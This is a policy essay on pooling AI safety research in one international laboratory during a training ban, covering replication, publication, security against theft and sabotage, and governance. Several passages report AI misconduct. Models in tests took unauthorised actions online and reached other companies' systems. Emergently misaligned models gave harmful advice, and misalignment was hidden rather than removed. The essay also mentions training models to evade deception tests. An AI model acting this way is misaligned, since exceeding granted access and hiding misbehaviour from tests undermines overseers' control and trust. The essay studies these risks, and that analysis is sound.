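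These figures cover all kinds of AI research, and safety research may differ. The agents' abilities are also uneven. OpenAI's succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those involving writing the code that delivers models to users. People still choose the problems and decide whether to believe the answers. Judging the answers is especially hard in misalignment research, because a model may be trying to mislead them.

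Computing power and access to good models now limit research more than they used to, relative to the number of experts. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers who used AI at that rate for 250 days a year would need about $600 million a year, excluding the cost of experiments. Few universities could afford that, which strengthens the case for pooling money. But heavier use of AI also makes a shared building less necessary, because agents can work in any data centre and scientists can supervise them from home.

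The facility would also need capable models to do some of its work. During a ban, the best available would probably be those companies had trained before it began. If the companies kept using these while the facility had only older models, safety researchers could fall behind the people they were supposed to advise.

Agents could also give every team the same blind spots. If five teams all use copies of one model to suggest ideas and check results, their combined chance of success could fall from 67% towards the figures in the lower rows of the table. Buying agents from several companies would reduce this risk. The laboratory could also ask some researchers to write down their own hypotheses before consulting an agent, though they might find that frustratingly slow.

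### Who could dispute a result?

If exempt research were legal in only one place, nobody outside could repeat the facility's most important experiments. The research that followed *Emergent Misalignment* shows why outside replication matters.

Four months after the discovery, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published a study that reproduced and extended it. They trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and every set of bad advice made it broadly misaligned. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. They also found a pattern of internal activity in all the misaligned models they examined, which might serve as an early warning. A little more training on harmless examples removed the problem, and 200 examples were enough for the model trained on insecure code.

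*Knowingly Wrong* describes later experiments in which Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that harmless training can hide misalignment without removing it. Their models behaved well in general tests but misbehaved when a question resembled the original training data. Developers would like the earlier result to be true because the fix is so easy, but a company that had relied only on that first study might have released a model that was still dangerous in some situations.

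A single laboratory might have found the same flaw, but its managers would have had to use scarce computing time to check a success they had already announced. They could reduce the temptation to skip such checks by giving a permanent share of the computing budget to a second team whose only job was to disprove the first team's findings. The two teams should preferably report to different directors, and outside scientists could nominate experiments for the second team to repeat. These measures would be weaker than having an independent researcher in another country try to prove the facility wrong, especially if non-compete clauses like MAGIC's kept staff from continuing the argument elsewhere after they resigned.

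Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson raise a broader form of this worry in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They discuss merging Western companies' AGI projects, but several of their arguments also apply to a safety laboratory. They expect a merged project to be more bureaucratic and possibly less innovative. Competing companies have reasons to scrutinise one another's systems, publish safety research and offer safer products, and a merger would remove those reasons. It would also leave fewer outsiders with both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing.

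Hadshar and Davidson are particularly concerned about the power a single project would have. The project could promise openness and accept limits on its authority, but its leaders could break those promises more easily than a company could ignore its competitors. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, though they call the overall effect very unclear.

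An exempt-research laboratory would be less powerful than an AGI project because it would have no products to sell and, ideally, no models far ahead of everyone else's. Its power would come from its knowledge, because governments would have to rely on it to tell them which models were dangerous and whether the ban could safely end. If its staff said that the ban should continue, they would also be arguing for their own jobs, and no one else would have the evidence to contradict them. States would need some protection against this, no matter who they agreed should control the laboratory.

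### Who decides what to publish?

The main reply to Hadshar and Davidson is that some results should not circulate freely. If the facility discovered a cheap way to make an ordinary model much better at hacking, publishing it would let thousands of people check it, but some of them would use it. Competition would not help, because a company eager to look responsible might publish the method first. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want MAGIC to vet its results.

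That is a good reason to withhold particular methods, but not to keep everything secret. Developers mainly needed the warning in *Emergent Misalignment* that narrow training can have broad effects. The paper also gave malicious users a method, but they could already train an open model directly on harmful material. A six-month review before publication would have added little security, and it would have delayed OpenAI's study if its researchers had learned of the discovery only from the published paper.

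The facility could therefore publish each result after a short, fixed period, such as thirty days, unless reviewers identified a specific way to misuse it. For the few results they held back, the facility could still, for example, send developers a test that detects a dangerous behaviour but not the data that produces it, much as software companies distribute a security fix before explaining the flaw. Skilled attackers can sometimes work out the flaw from the fix, so a very dangerous result might have to go only to companies the facility trusted.

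Someone would have to choose those companies. If the facility warned American developers in March and Chinese developers in June, the delay would give American companies a commercial advantage and leave Chinese companies' users at risk. A rule that every member's developers receive the same warning on the same day would avoid this, but a warning sent to more companies would be more likely to leak.

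Reviewers might also hold back results because they embarrass a member state or one of its companies. The treaty could make that harder by requiring reviewers to give written reasons and by letting scientists appeal to experts from other countries. The facility could also publish how many papers it withheld each year, with a general description of each. Outsiders would then know how much research was being withheld, though they still couldn't check the science.

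## Would one site be easier to protect from theft and sabotage?

A laboratory that keeps its most dangerous findings secret has to guard them. Its computers would hold models that scientists had trained to deceive or hack, and its staff would know how to make more. Thieves might want the models or the knowledge, and a government that distrusted the project might prefer to destroy the laboratory.

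### A smaller target and a richer prize

In a note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson consider how merging Western AGI projects would affect security. A merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would have more money for defence than any of the separate projects, and probably more help from government experts. But it would also be a more valuable target, so attackers might try harder and start earlier, before the defences were ready. If it grew big enough, it could have more weak points than the projects it replaced, because every extra employee and building is another way in. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project's weights would be harder to steal, but they can't say whether this would outweigh attackers' stronger motive.

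They worry most about theft by China, which would probably be a member of an international laboratory. Some of the most likely spies would therefore already have access to the building.

Supporters of a single site can reply that laboratories holding the same secrets are only as secure as the weakest of them. Suppose four laboratories each have a 2% chance of theft each year, and a fifth, with a small security team, has a 15% chance. The chance of at least one theft in a year is about 22%, compared with 8% without the fifth laboratory. Hadshar and Davidson think the US government could require strong security at several projects, but it would be harder to hold laboratories in forty countries to one standard.

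The single site's advantage also depends on how much the laboratories' secrets overlap. If five laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of theft per year, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. If all five hold the same secrets, one theft exposes everything, so a single site is better whenever its own yearly risk is below 23%.

If each laboratory holds a different fifth of the secrets, the five together lose an average of 5% of them a year. A theft from a single site would take everything, so the site's annual risk would have to be below 5% to do better on average. Real laboratories would have some secrets in common but not all. If all five held the same half of the secrets and divided the other half among themselves, the break-even risk for a single site would be about 14%.

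Attackers would probably respond to the change. Suppose the 5% comes from one serious attempt a year on each laboratory. If all five attempts moved to the single site and each still had a 5% chance of success, the risk there would also be 23%. Better defences might halve the chance per attempt and cut the yearly risk to 12%. But if the site was a more valuable target and attracted ten attempts a year instead of five, the risk would rise back to 22%.

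The risk also accumulates over time, and nobody can recall stolen weights. If each site has a 5% chance of theft each year, a single site has a 40% chance of at least one theft within ten years, and five sites have a 92% chance. Neither risk is acceptable for very dangerous models, so the quality of security matters at least as much as the number of sites.

### How secure would it need to be?

The best-known scale for security against model theft comes from RAND (2024), an American research organisation. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways to steal a model, from guessing passwords to military takeover, and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attackers a system could probably stop.

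| Level | Attackers it should stop | What they might put into one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million (insiders have less money but more access) |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
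| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

At SL2, an organisation keeps its weights on servers and off personal laptops. At SL3, it limits who can work with the weights and requires those people to use software that hinders copying. SL4 adds isolated storage, a ban on personal devices nearby and hardware that caps how fast data can leave. If the cap were one megabyte per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days, long enough that someone might notice. A model with 32 billion weights, the size of the open model that Betley and colleagues retrained, takes up about 64 gigabytes and could be copied in about 18 hours.

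RAND notes that commercial models are hard to isolate because they usually have to stay online for customers. A laboratory for exempt research would have no customers, so it could disconnect its computers from outside networks, as in the proposal for MAGIC. However, many of its scientists would still need direct access to the weights.

States would be among the most likely attackers, so the facility should aim for Security Level 5 (SL5). Engineers are still working out what SL5 requires, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is only a first revision. Sella Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach it. Pooling research may help most with this level of security, because if SL5 is extremely expensive, governments might be able to afford it at one site but not at forty.

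Money may not be enough to protect the site. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states without government help. An American project could ask American intelligence agencies for protection. An international one would need help from the American and Chinese agencies that are best at breaking into such places, and whichever agency designed the security would know how to get past it. Each country would probably insist on inspecting the other's equipment, which would slow construction.

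### Where companies stand now

The speaker in *Security*, a talk posted by the research group FAR.AI, notes that companies do not publish their security levels. He says researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, though he expects this to become rarer. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's levels from weights to research methods. They think most frontier developers may already follow the practices required at the two lowest levels, and that companies could reach the third without changing radically. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures were not meant to stop the most sophisticated state attackers. Leading companies are therefore probably around SL2 or SL3, well short of what the facility would need.

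Two incidents in October 2026 fit that estimate. In the first, a security startup called Cathedral used AI agents to break into Anthropic. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through sales, personnel and IT software that Anthropic had bought from other companies. They reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic says they did not reach its model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

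Cathedral was testing under a programme that invites outsiders to look for weaknesses, but it and Anthropic disagree about how serious the breach was and whether Cathedral disclosed all its testing. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's account that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and attacking a supplier's software. Anthropic also says its monitoring had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

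The second incident involved an insider. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television on 30 September. The room had no camera, so the company installed one. According to the criminal complaint, the camera filmed an engineer checking behind the television. Police arrested the engineer on 9 October. OpenAI says it has no sign that the employee improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. The complaint gives no purpose for the recordings. Ifeng reported in November 2026 that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

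The weights apparently stayed safe in both cases, but meeting transcripts, staff messages and conference room conversations can reveal how a company builds its models. A single facility would also hold meetings and need payroll software.

### Insiders at an international laboratory

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who were most worried about leaks through people. A spy might bribe, blackmail or seduce an employee, or get an accomplice hired. Often spies don't need to do any of this, because employees say too much at conferences and parties. Workshop participants thought that even an idea as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call.

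Moving everyone to one site does not obviously reduce the risk from insiders. Suppose one employee in 10,000 becomes a spy in any given year. A laboratory where 1,000 people have access to secrets would have about a 10% chance of gaining a spy each year. Five laboratories with 200 such people each would together have the same chance. A single site therefore reduces the risk only if fewer people need access.

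Los Alamos, where American and British scientists designed the first atomic bombs, had many of the protections a single site can offer. It was remote and fenced, and military censors read the scientists' mail. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, arrived with the British team in August 1944. He had been passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union since 1941. The Americans had relied on Britain's assurance that its scientists were trustworthy.

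Oppenheimer let scientists at Los Alamos talk across departments because it helped the work, and Klaus Fuchs, a German-born theorist, saw much of the design. In June 1945, he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy, and Fuchs confessed the following January. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Excluding foreigners would not have kept the secret, because Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, independently gave the Soviets information about the same bomb.

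A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got his secrets while working for a contractor. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had set up a company called Urenco to enrich uranium using fast-spinning centrifuges. In 1972 Khan joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 the firm sent him to the enrichment plant at Almelo for about 16 days to help translate secret German centrifuge designs into Dutch. The partners needed a translator because they spoke different languages, and Khan had only a low-level security clearance.

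Khan returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for its bombs, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

An AI laboratory would face both problems. An American security officer could check a Chinese scientist's past only with China's help, and the reverse would also be true. Governments could threaten employees' relatives at home. Translators, cleaners and technicians would need vetting as strict as the scientists'.

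Companies have insider problems too. In March 2024 the US Justice Department announced charges against a Google engineer accused of copying AI secrets to a personal account while secretly tied to Chinese AI companies. But a company can tell its employees not to report to a foreign government. At a shared facility, some staff would be there partly to reassure their governments that nobody was cheating. The treaty would have to let them report what kind of work was under way but not its methods, and they would sometimes find it hard to separate the two.

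### What staff would take home

A member state could also learn a lot without stealing anything. About two dozen scientists from the British mission worked at Los Alamos during the war. In 1946 the US Congress ended most nuclear cooperation with other countries, including Britain. British scientists then designed their own bomb, relying heavily on what they remembered from Los Alamos, and tested it in October 1952.

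A member country of an AI facility could use the same kind of knowledge in a *breakout*, an open or secret rush to build a prohibited system before others can stop it. Its scientists would come home knowing which experiments had failed, which training methods had worked and how to hide a model's abilities from a test, and guards could not stop them from taking that knowledge with them.

Stolen weights let a thief use one model, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. They add that the thief still needs chips, data and good engineers to use the method, so a treaty that kept track of large computing clusters would limit the damage. But a ban could keep secrets valuable for longer. A method normally loses value when rivals discover it themselves or find a better one, and a ban would slow both.

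Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the main defence is to separate staff into compartments, as MAGIC would, but AI assistants can undermine this. An assistant that can search all of a laboratory's code may show employees material from a compartment they aren't allowed to enter. At the two highest security levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect restrictions on travel and communication, and specially shielded rooms. These measures could discourage good scientists from joining.

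The facility could make a breakout less rewarding by studying how models fail rather than developing new ways to make them more capable. This wouldn't remove the problem, since a state that knew all the best tests for deception could train its model to pass them.

### If attackers want to stop the work

Thieves need a laboratory to keep working, at least until they have what they want. Saboteurs want to shut it down or ruin its results. Suppose an attack has a 5% yearly chance of closing any given laboratory for a year, and compare five equal laboratories with a single site that does all their work:

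| | Five laboratories | Single site |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the work lost | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that at least one site closes | 23% | 5% |
| Chance that all the work stops | About 1 in 3 million | 5% |

The average loss is the same, so a single site would lose less work on average only if it were harder to sabotage than each of the five. Even then, one successful attack could stop all the work, and under exclusivity no other laboratory could legally take over. The figure of 1 in 3 million is too optimistic, though, because it assumes that the attacks are independent. If all five laboratories used the same flawed software, a single attack could close them all.

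Storing backup copies of models and data elsewhere would let scientists restart sooner. But every copy is another target for thieves, and RAND lists badly protected copies among the ways attackers get hold of weights.

An attacker does not need a state's resources to attempt sabotage. In 2026, according to KSL NewsRadio, San Francisco police arrested a man at OpenAI's headquarters and recovered incendiary devices and a jug of kerosene. Investigators say he told security staff he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Guards at one well-protected site should be able to stop someone like that. States have better tools and may try to keep the damage from being noticed.

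Around 2009 a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, infected computers at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, even though they were not connected to the internet. The worm made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while showing operators normal readings, and it probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Iran had built them from designs it got through Khan's network.

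A similar attack on an AI laboratory might quietly alter test results so that a dangerous model looked safe. Because no outside laboratory would be allowed to repeat the test, the facility's own staff would have to catch the error.

### Would shared ownership deter an attack?

Some strategists see the threat of sabotage as a source of stability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state would attack a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain permanent dominance. It might start with spying, move on to cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Because every major power could do this to the others, none could count on winning a race, so all of them have a reason to hold back. The paper calls this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It suggests building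 data centres far from cities so that fewer people would die in an attack.

A state can sabotage only what it can find, and a secret group with eight chips is much harder to find than a large data centre. The state also has to judge how close its rival is to a breakthrough. If it overestimates its rival's progress, it could start a war over a project that posed no threat.

Shared ownership should remove much of the motive for such an attack. If China had its own scientists inside the facility, it could see that the United States was not about to gain a decisive lead there. Bombing the site would also kill Chinese citizens and destroy Chinese investments. The United States would have the same reasons not to attack.

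The protection would be weaker against states that had not joined. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that France had built in Iraq. The presence of foreign workers didn't prevent the attack. Israel said it had chosen a Sunday to spare them, but a Frenchman was among the dead.

A member planning a breakout would also have a motive to sabotage the laboratory, because its staff would be best able to explain how the member's new system worked or might be stopped. That member could call its own scientists home on some pretext before attacking. Other members might attack because they thought the host state was about to seize the site. Shared ownership therefore probably deters members that expect the treaty to last, but does much less to deter one that is preparing to leave.

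Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a centralised American AGI project plan in detail for military threats and stolen weights, and for sabotage attempts as the project nears its goal. A laboratory limited to exempt research would not be building AGI, so it should alarm outsiders less if they believed its stated purpose. Regular visits by scientists from non-member states might help persuade them, though each visitor would add to the risk of theft.

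### Letting a dangerous model out by accident

A dangerous model can also get out without being stolen, as happened when Anthropic's agents hacked other companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that testers had deliberately switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and that a test environment run by another company was set up wrongly, which gave the models internet access. Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) reports that Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found four tests in which models had reached the internet, all in environments built by the same partner.

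Public laboratories have similar accidents. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

These models gained access to other organisations' computers. It would be worse if a copy of a model's weights got out and kept running on unmonitored machines, because others could copy it again before anyone shut it down.

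A single site would have some security advantages. Staff would not need to send dangerous models from one laboratory to another, and they could physically disconnect the whole test area from the internet. They might then need to build a large imitation of the internet to test what a model would do online.

But the number of accidents depends mainly on how many dangerous experiments people run and how carefully they run them, and moving the experiments into one building would not change either. Anthropic's four tests also show how one supplier's mistake can recur wherever people use its product. If five laboratories built their test environments separately, they would make more kinds of mistakes, but each mistake would affect fewer experiments. They could also take turns closing for repairs. After a serious accident at a single facility, managers might have to stop all exempt research until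 they found the cause.

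## Which states would agree, and on what terms?

As of early December 2026, no government has publicly endorsed a single facility for exempt research. A state would probably agree to one only if it expected to gain more than it gave up. It would gain access to the laboratory's results and assurance that its rivals were not secretly pulling ahead. In return, it would end its own exempt research, let foreigners learn some of its secrets, and accept the risk of other states taking control of the laboratory.

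The gain from a single laboratory depends on the alternative. Most of the assurance would come from the ban on frontier training and the inspections that enforce it, and a state could have both while licensing its own laboratories. A single facility would make cheating easier to recognise but hardly easier to find, so some governments might see it as a small improvement that requires a large sacrifice.

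### The leader and its closest rival

The United States has the strongest AI companies, so it would give up the most. Much of the research that would have to move or stop is American, and other countries would most like to learn American methods. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft agreement would sacrifice the American lead and that inspections could leak sensitive information. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

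Suppose American officials see a 10% chance that China will gain a decisive lead in AI without a treaty, while Chinese officials see a 40% chance that the United States will. Suppose also that a treaty with good inspections would cut both estimates to 5%. The Chinese estimate would then fall by 35 percentage points and the American one by only 5.

Suppose the laboratory is in one of the two countries, and the other sees an added 5% chance that the host will seize it and pull ahead. China would still be 30 points better off with a laboratory in the United States. If the laboratory were in China, the United States would gain nothing and would also give up its lead.

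These invented figures leave out the risk that someone builds an AI system nobody can control, which would harm both countries. If the treaty also cut that risk from 20% to 5%, each country would gain another 15 points, and the United States would have a much better reason to join. American consent therefore depends largely on whether its leaders fear the technology more than they fear China.

MacAskill makes a similar distinction in his proposal for Forethought, "Intelsat for AGI". If American leaders expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, they would join an international project mainly to share its costs, but they would accept much larger sacrifices if they expect AI to start improving itself very rapidly. He thinks the first situation is more likely.

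China would gain more assurance, and its scientists would learn from American colleagues. But a halt could also make China's temporary gap with the United States permanent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying China is "probably many years behind" in making AI chips. The MIRI draft restricts work on better chips, so China could not close that gap during the halt. Chinese leaders who expected to overtake the United States eventually would have little reason to stop now. They might also see the inspections as spying, much as the Soviet Union did in the 1940s.

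### Countries that make the chips

A few countries control essential steps in making advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips. South Korea supplies memory, while Japan and Germany supply materials, equipment and optics.

These countries have less exempt research to lose than the United States, and the ban would be hard to enforce without their records of where the chips went. They could demand a real say in return. MacAskill suggests that they could threaten to stop supplying the United States, or to supply China instead. He thinks even threats that weren't very credible might work, because he is asking the United States for so little. But most of these countries rely on American military protection, so carrying out the threats would be dangerous.

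Chipmakers would also lose sales, because a research laboratory would buy far fewer chips than the companies whose training runs the treaty had stopped. They might want compensation or guaranteed orders for chips that run existing models.

Taiwan has the most leverage but the weakest diplomatic position. MacAskill excludes it from the founding members to make Chinese participation more likely, though it could join later as "Chinese Taipei". Taiwan's government might reasonably worry that the United States and China would settle its future in the same negotiation. Xi Jinping raised both AI safety and Taiwan with President Trump when they met in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

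### Middle powers and states with little AI

A middle power's decision would depend on how much access it already has to frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading companies' models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before their release. If only the international laboratory could do the most sensitive tests, Britain would give up running them at its own institute in return for a share in a laboratory it does not control. A country with capable scientists but no such access would lose less, and its researchers might get to study frontier models for the first time.

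Countries with almost no AI research seem to give up nothing by signing, but they may not gain much. If the United States and China stop building dangerous systems, these countries are safer whether or not they sign. They might want something more in return for signing, such as training for their scientists or early warning of dangerous models. Scher and colleagues expect that access to AI infrastructure and security benefits would attract most states, and that sanctions could put pressure on the rest.

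Some states may refuse on principle. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep nuclear weapons and barred all other members from having them. India, which had no bomb at the time, refused to sign and has objected ever since that the treaty permanently divides the world into two classes. It probably also refused because it wanted to keep the option of a bomb, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974. A country without an AI industry could likewise object to giving up the right to start exempt research, particularly if the United States and China kept vetoes over the laboratory and it had none.

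A country's refusal to join the treaty would matter because an exempt experiment may need only eight chips, so that country could host researchers who wanted to avoid the rules.

### What governments said in 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but not to limit research. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of Xi's state visit to Washington in September. One item covers a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents, but no item mentions research limits, inspections or a shared laboratory. Stan points out that the American fact sheet does not define "incident".

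The White House has also ruled out going much further. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but Xinhua's account does not describe a joint commitment. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Xinhua's account does not mention such an agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. A promise about military decisions would not restrict research.

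In Shenzhen the same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) gives the phrase as "globalist regulation". A president who opposed only globalist rules might accept strict American ones. But on either version, Trump would be unlikely to give an international laboratory the sole right to do a kind of research that American companies do now.

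China has been more willing to set up international bodies. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will be based there. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes its aims as promoting cooperation and global governance and making AI beneficial, safe and fair. These aims are broad enough to include a shared laboratory, but the report does not mention one, or any ban on research. China also gives up little by supporting cooperation while the United States refuses to be bound.

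Some middle powers are dealing with both sides. The new organisation's founders include Indonesia and, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), Brazil. In November the US Commerce Department listed both countries, along with Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, as places where data centres need an American licence for advanced chips. The rule is meant to stop China from renting computing power abroad. These governments might welcome a laboratory that included both the United States and China, but a laboratory led by either country could force them to take sides.

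The European Union mainly wants AI capacity of its own. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres where European companies and scientists could train advanced models. The Commission compared the plan to CERN. However, a treaty like MIRI's would forbid the largest training runs at these centres. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes that other middle powers pool their resources in a similar way.

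### Where the laboratory would stand

The host state's police and army would be close enough to try to seize the laboratory, and the American consultants of 1946 doubted that any international guard could hold a site against such forces. A government that seized the building would get the models, the chips, the records of failed experiments and perhaps some of the staff.

How much a host gained from stealing a model or method would depend on its other resources. The United States or China could move it to large data centres within days and assign thousands of engineers to it. A small country without an AI industry could do much less with it, though it could sell what it stole or give in to pressure from a larger neighbour. This is a good argument for a small host such as Singapore, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest in the MAGIC proposal. But the United States has just put Singapore on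 its list of countries whose chip imports need a licence, which suggests that it might not trust Singapore with the laboratory.

A host can also cause trouble without seizing anything. In 1988 the United States refused Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, a visa to address the United Nations in New York. The General Assembly moved its session to Geneva so that he could speak. If a host turned away a Chinese engineer or an American inspector, an AI laboratory could not temporarily move to another country. The treaty would need to guarantee entry for accredited staff, and the laboratory should preferably have its own power supply so that it does not depend on the host's.

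The treaty could also make seizing the laboratory less rewarding. If the host seized it, every other member could automatically receive a backup of the models and records and be free to resume exempt research at home. The host would then have a lead of weeks instead of years. However, a member that wanted the backups might try to provoke a crisis to get them.

### Two ways to share control

Scher and colleagues designed their system of control for a ban, and MacAskill designed his for a project to build AGI, but negotiators could adapt either one for an exempt-research laboratory.

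The MIRI draft creates an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Either can veto an exemption. Under the same rule at a shared laboratory, either country could block an experiment it saw as a cover for building a better model.

Either country could also halt the laboratory. If each vetoed 10% of proposals independently, 81% would survive. If relations worsened and each vetoed 30%, only 49% would. The council could admit other powerful states, but giving them vetoes would block more work. With nine members each vetoing 10%, 39% of proposals would survive. To keep the agreement flexible, Scher and colleagues want to limit how many parties must approve changes to it.

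MacAskill's scheme gives the United States 52% of the shares. The other eight founders have 15% between them, and 10% goes to all countries that respect the rules. Other countries and companies can buy the remaining 23% in stages. Countries vote in proportion to their shares, but companies have no vote. A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States can decide them alone.

Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or amending the treaty, need two-thirds of the votes. MacAskill's summary of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, or six of the nine, so any four of the other founders could block the United States. His draft treaty leaves out this second requirement.

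The omission could let the United States make even major decisions alone, unless the treaty counted unsold and non-voting shares in the total. Until someone buys the final 23% of shares, only 77% can carry votes. The United States holds 52 of those 77 percentage points, or 67.5%, slightly more than two-thirds. Its share of the vote would be the same if companies bought the whole 23%. The rule about founders would therefore be essential to the other members.

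MacAskill leaves China out of the founding members because he presumes the United States would refuse. China could join later and buy shares, but even the full 23% would be too little to block a major decision. Small countries would have almost no influence. Half of the 10% reserved for countries that follow the rules is divided equally, so with about 190 countries each would get less than 0.03%. The other half is divided by population, which would bring Laos, a founding member of China's new organisation, to roughly 0.03% in total.

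| | Mutual veto (Scher and colleagues) | Weighted votes (Forethought) |
|---|---|---|
| United States gains | A block on any Chinese project it distrusts | Control of ordinary decisions, half the computing power |
| United States gives up | The power to act without China | Sole control of weights; some major decisions, if founders must agree |
| China gains | Equal status and a block on American projects | Profits, the right to buy advanced chips, a minority vote |
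| China gives up | The power to act without the United States | Independent frontier training, with no veto, key or kill switch |
| Other states gain | Protection from a race, possible later seats on the council | Founders get keys and kill switches; others get a share of profits |
| Other states give up | Restricted research, with no vote on the first council | Independent frontier training, under American leadership |

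The United States would probably prefer MacAskill's terms, and China would probably prefer MIRI's. A laboratory without China would do little to reassure either country about the other, so the mutual veto is better for reassurance, even though it would be slower.

A compromise could limit the vetoes to decisions that might shift the balance of power, such as introducing a more capable model or moving weights off-site. A majority of all members could decide the budget, appointments and routine experiments. Smaller states would then have a real vote on most of the laboratory's work, and a dispute between the United States and China would not stop all of it.

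### Split weights and kill switches

MacAskill also wants technical limits on American power. If feasible, the project would encrypt its model weights and give each founder one part, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches for the data centres.

Splitting the weights works best while a model is in storage. A computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run or retrain the model, which misalignment researchers might do every day. A host that seized the building during an experiment might find usable copies in the machines' memory. The laboratory could reduce this risk by keeping most models encrypted and decrypting only the ones it needed that week.

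A kill switch that any member could use alone would give each member an unofficial veto over all research, including research the others had approved. If several members had to agree, a host might disconnect the switches while the members were still deliberating. A shutdown would also not erase what the staff already knew. Still, stopping an exempt-research laboratory for a few days is much less disruptive than stopping a commercial service with millions of users, so members could accept false alarms. A reasonable arrangement might let any member order a shutdown that ended after 72 hours unless others agreed to extend it.

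If the laboratory included China, the treaty could require an American key, a Chinese key and a third from another member to decrypt any dangerous model. The keys would physically enforce the mutual veto, but they would also let a government freeze the research by withholding its key.

### Staff, results and money

Governments would want their own people inside the laboratory, partly to watch the others. A quota for scientists would make this easy but could fill important jobs with the wrong people, as happened at ITER. It might be better for each major power to appoint a fixed number of observers with access to every project, while the director hired scientists on merit, subject to a limit on the number from any one country. Observers could still steal secrets, so the United States and China would probably argue about their numbers. American law treats sharing controlled technology with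 a foreign national as an export, so the United States would have to change its export rules or license exceptions before Chinese staff could work with such technology there.

A state that closes its own laboratories will also want a reliable right to the shared laboratory's results. Iran's investment in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company with a plant in France, shows how such a right can fail. In the 1970s Iran bought an indirect 10% share in the company and lent $1 billion towards the work. Iran and France fell into a long dispute after the Iranian revolution of 1979, and Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant. Iranian officials have since cited the case as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

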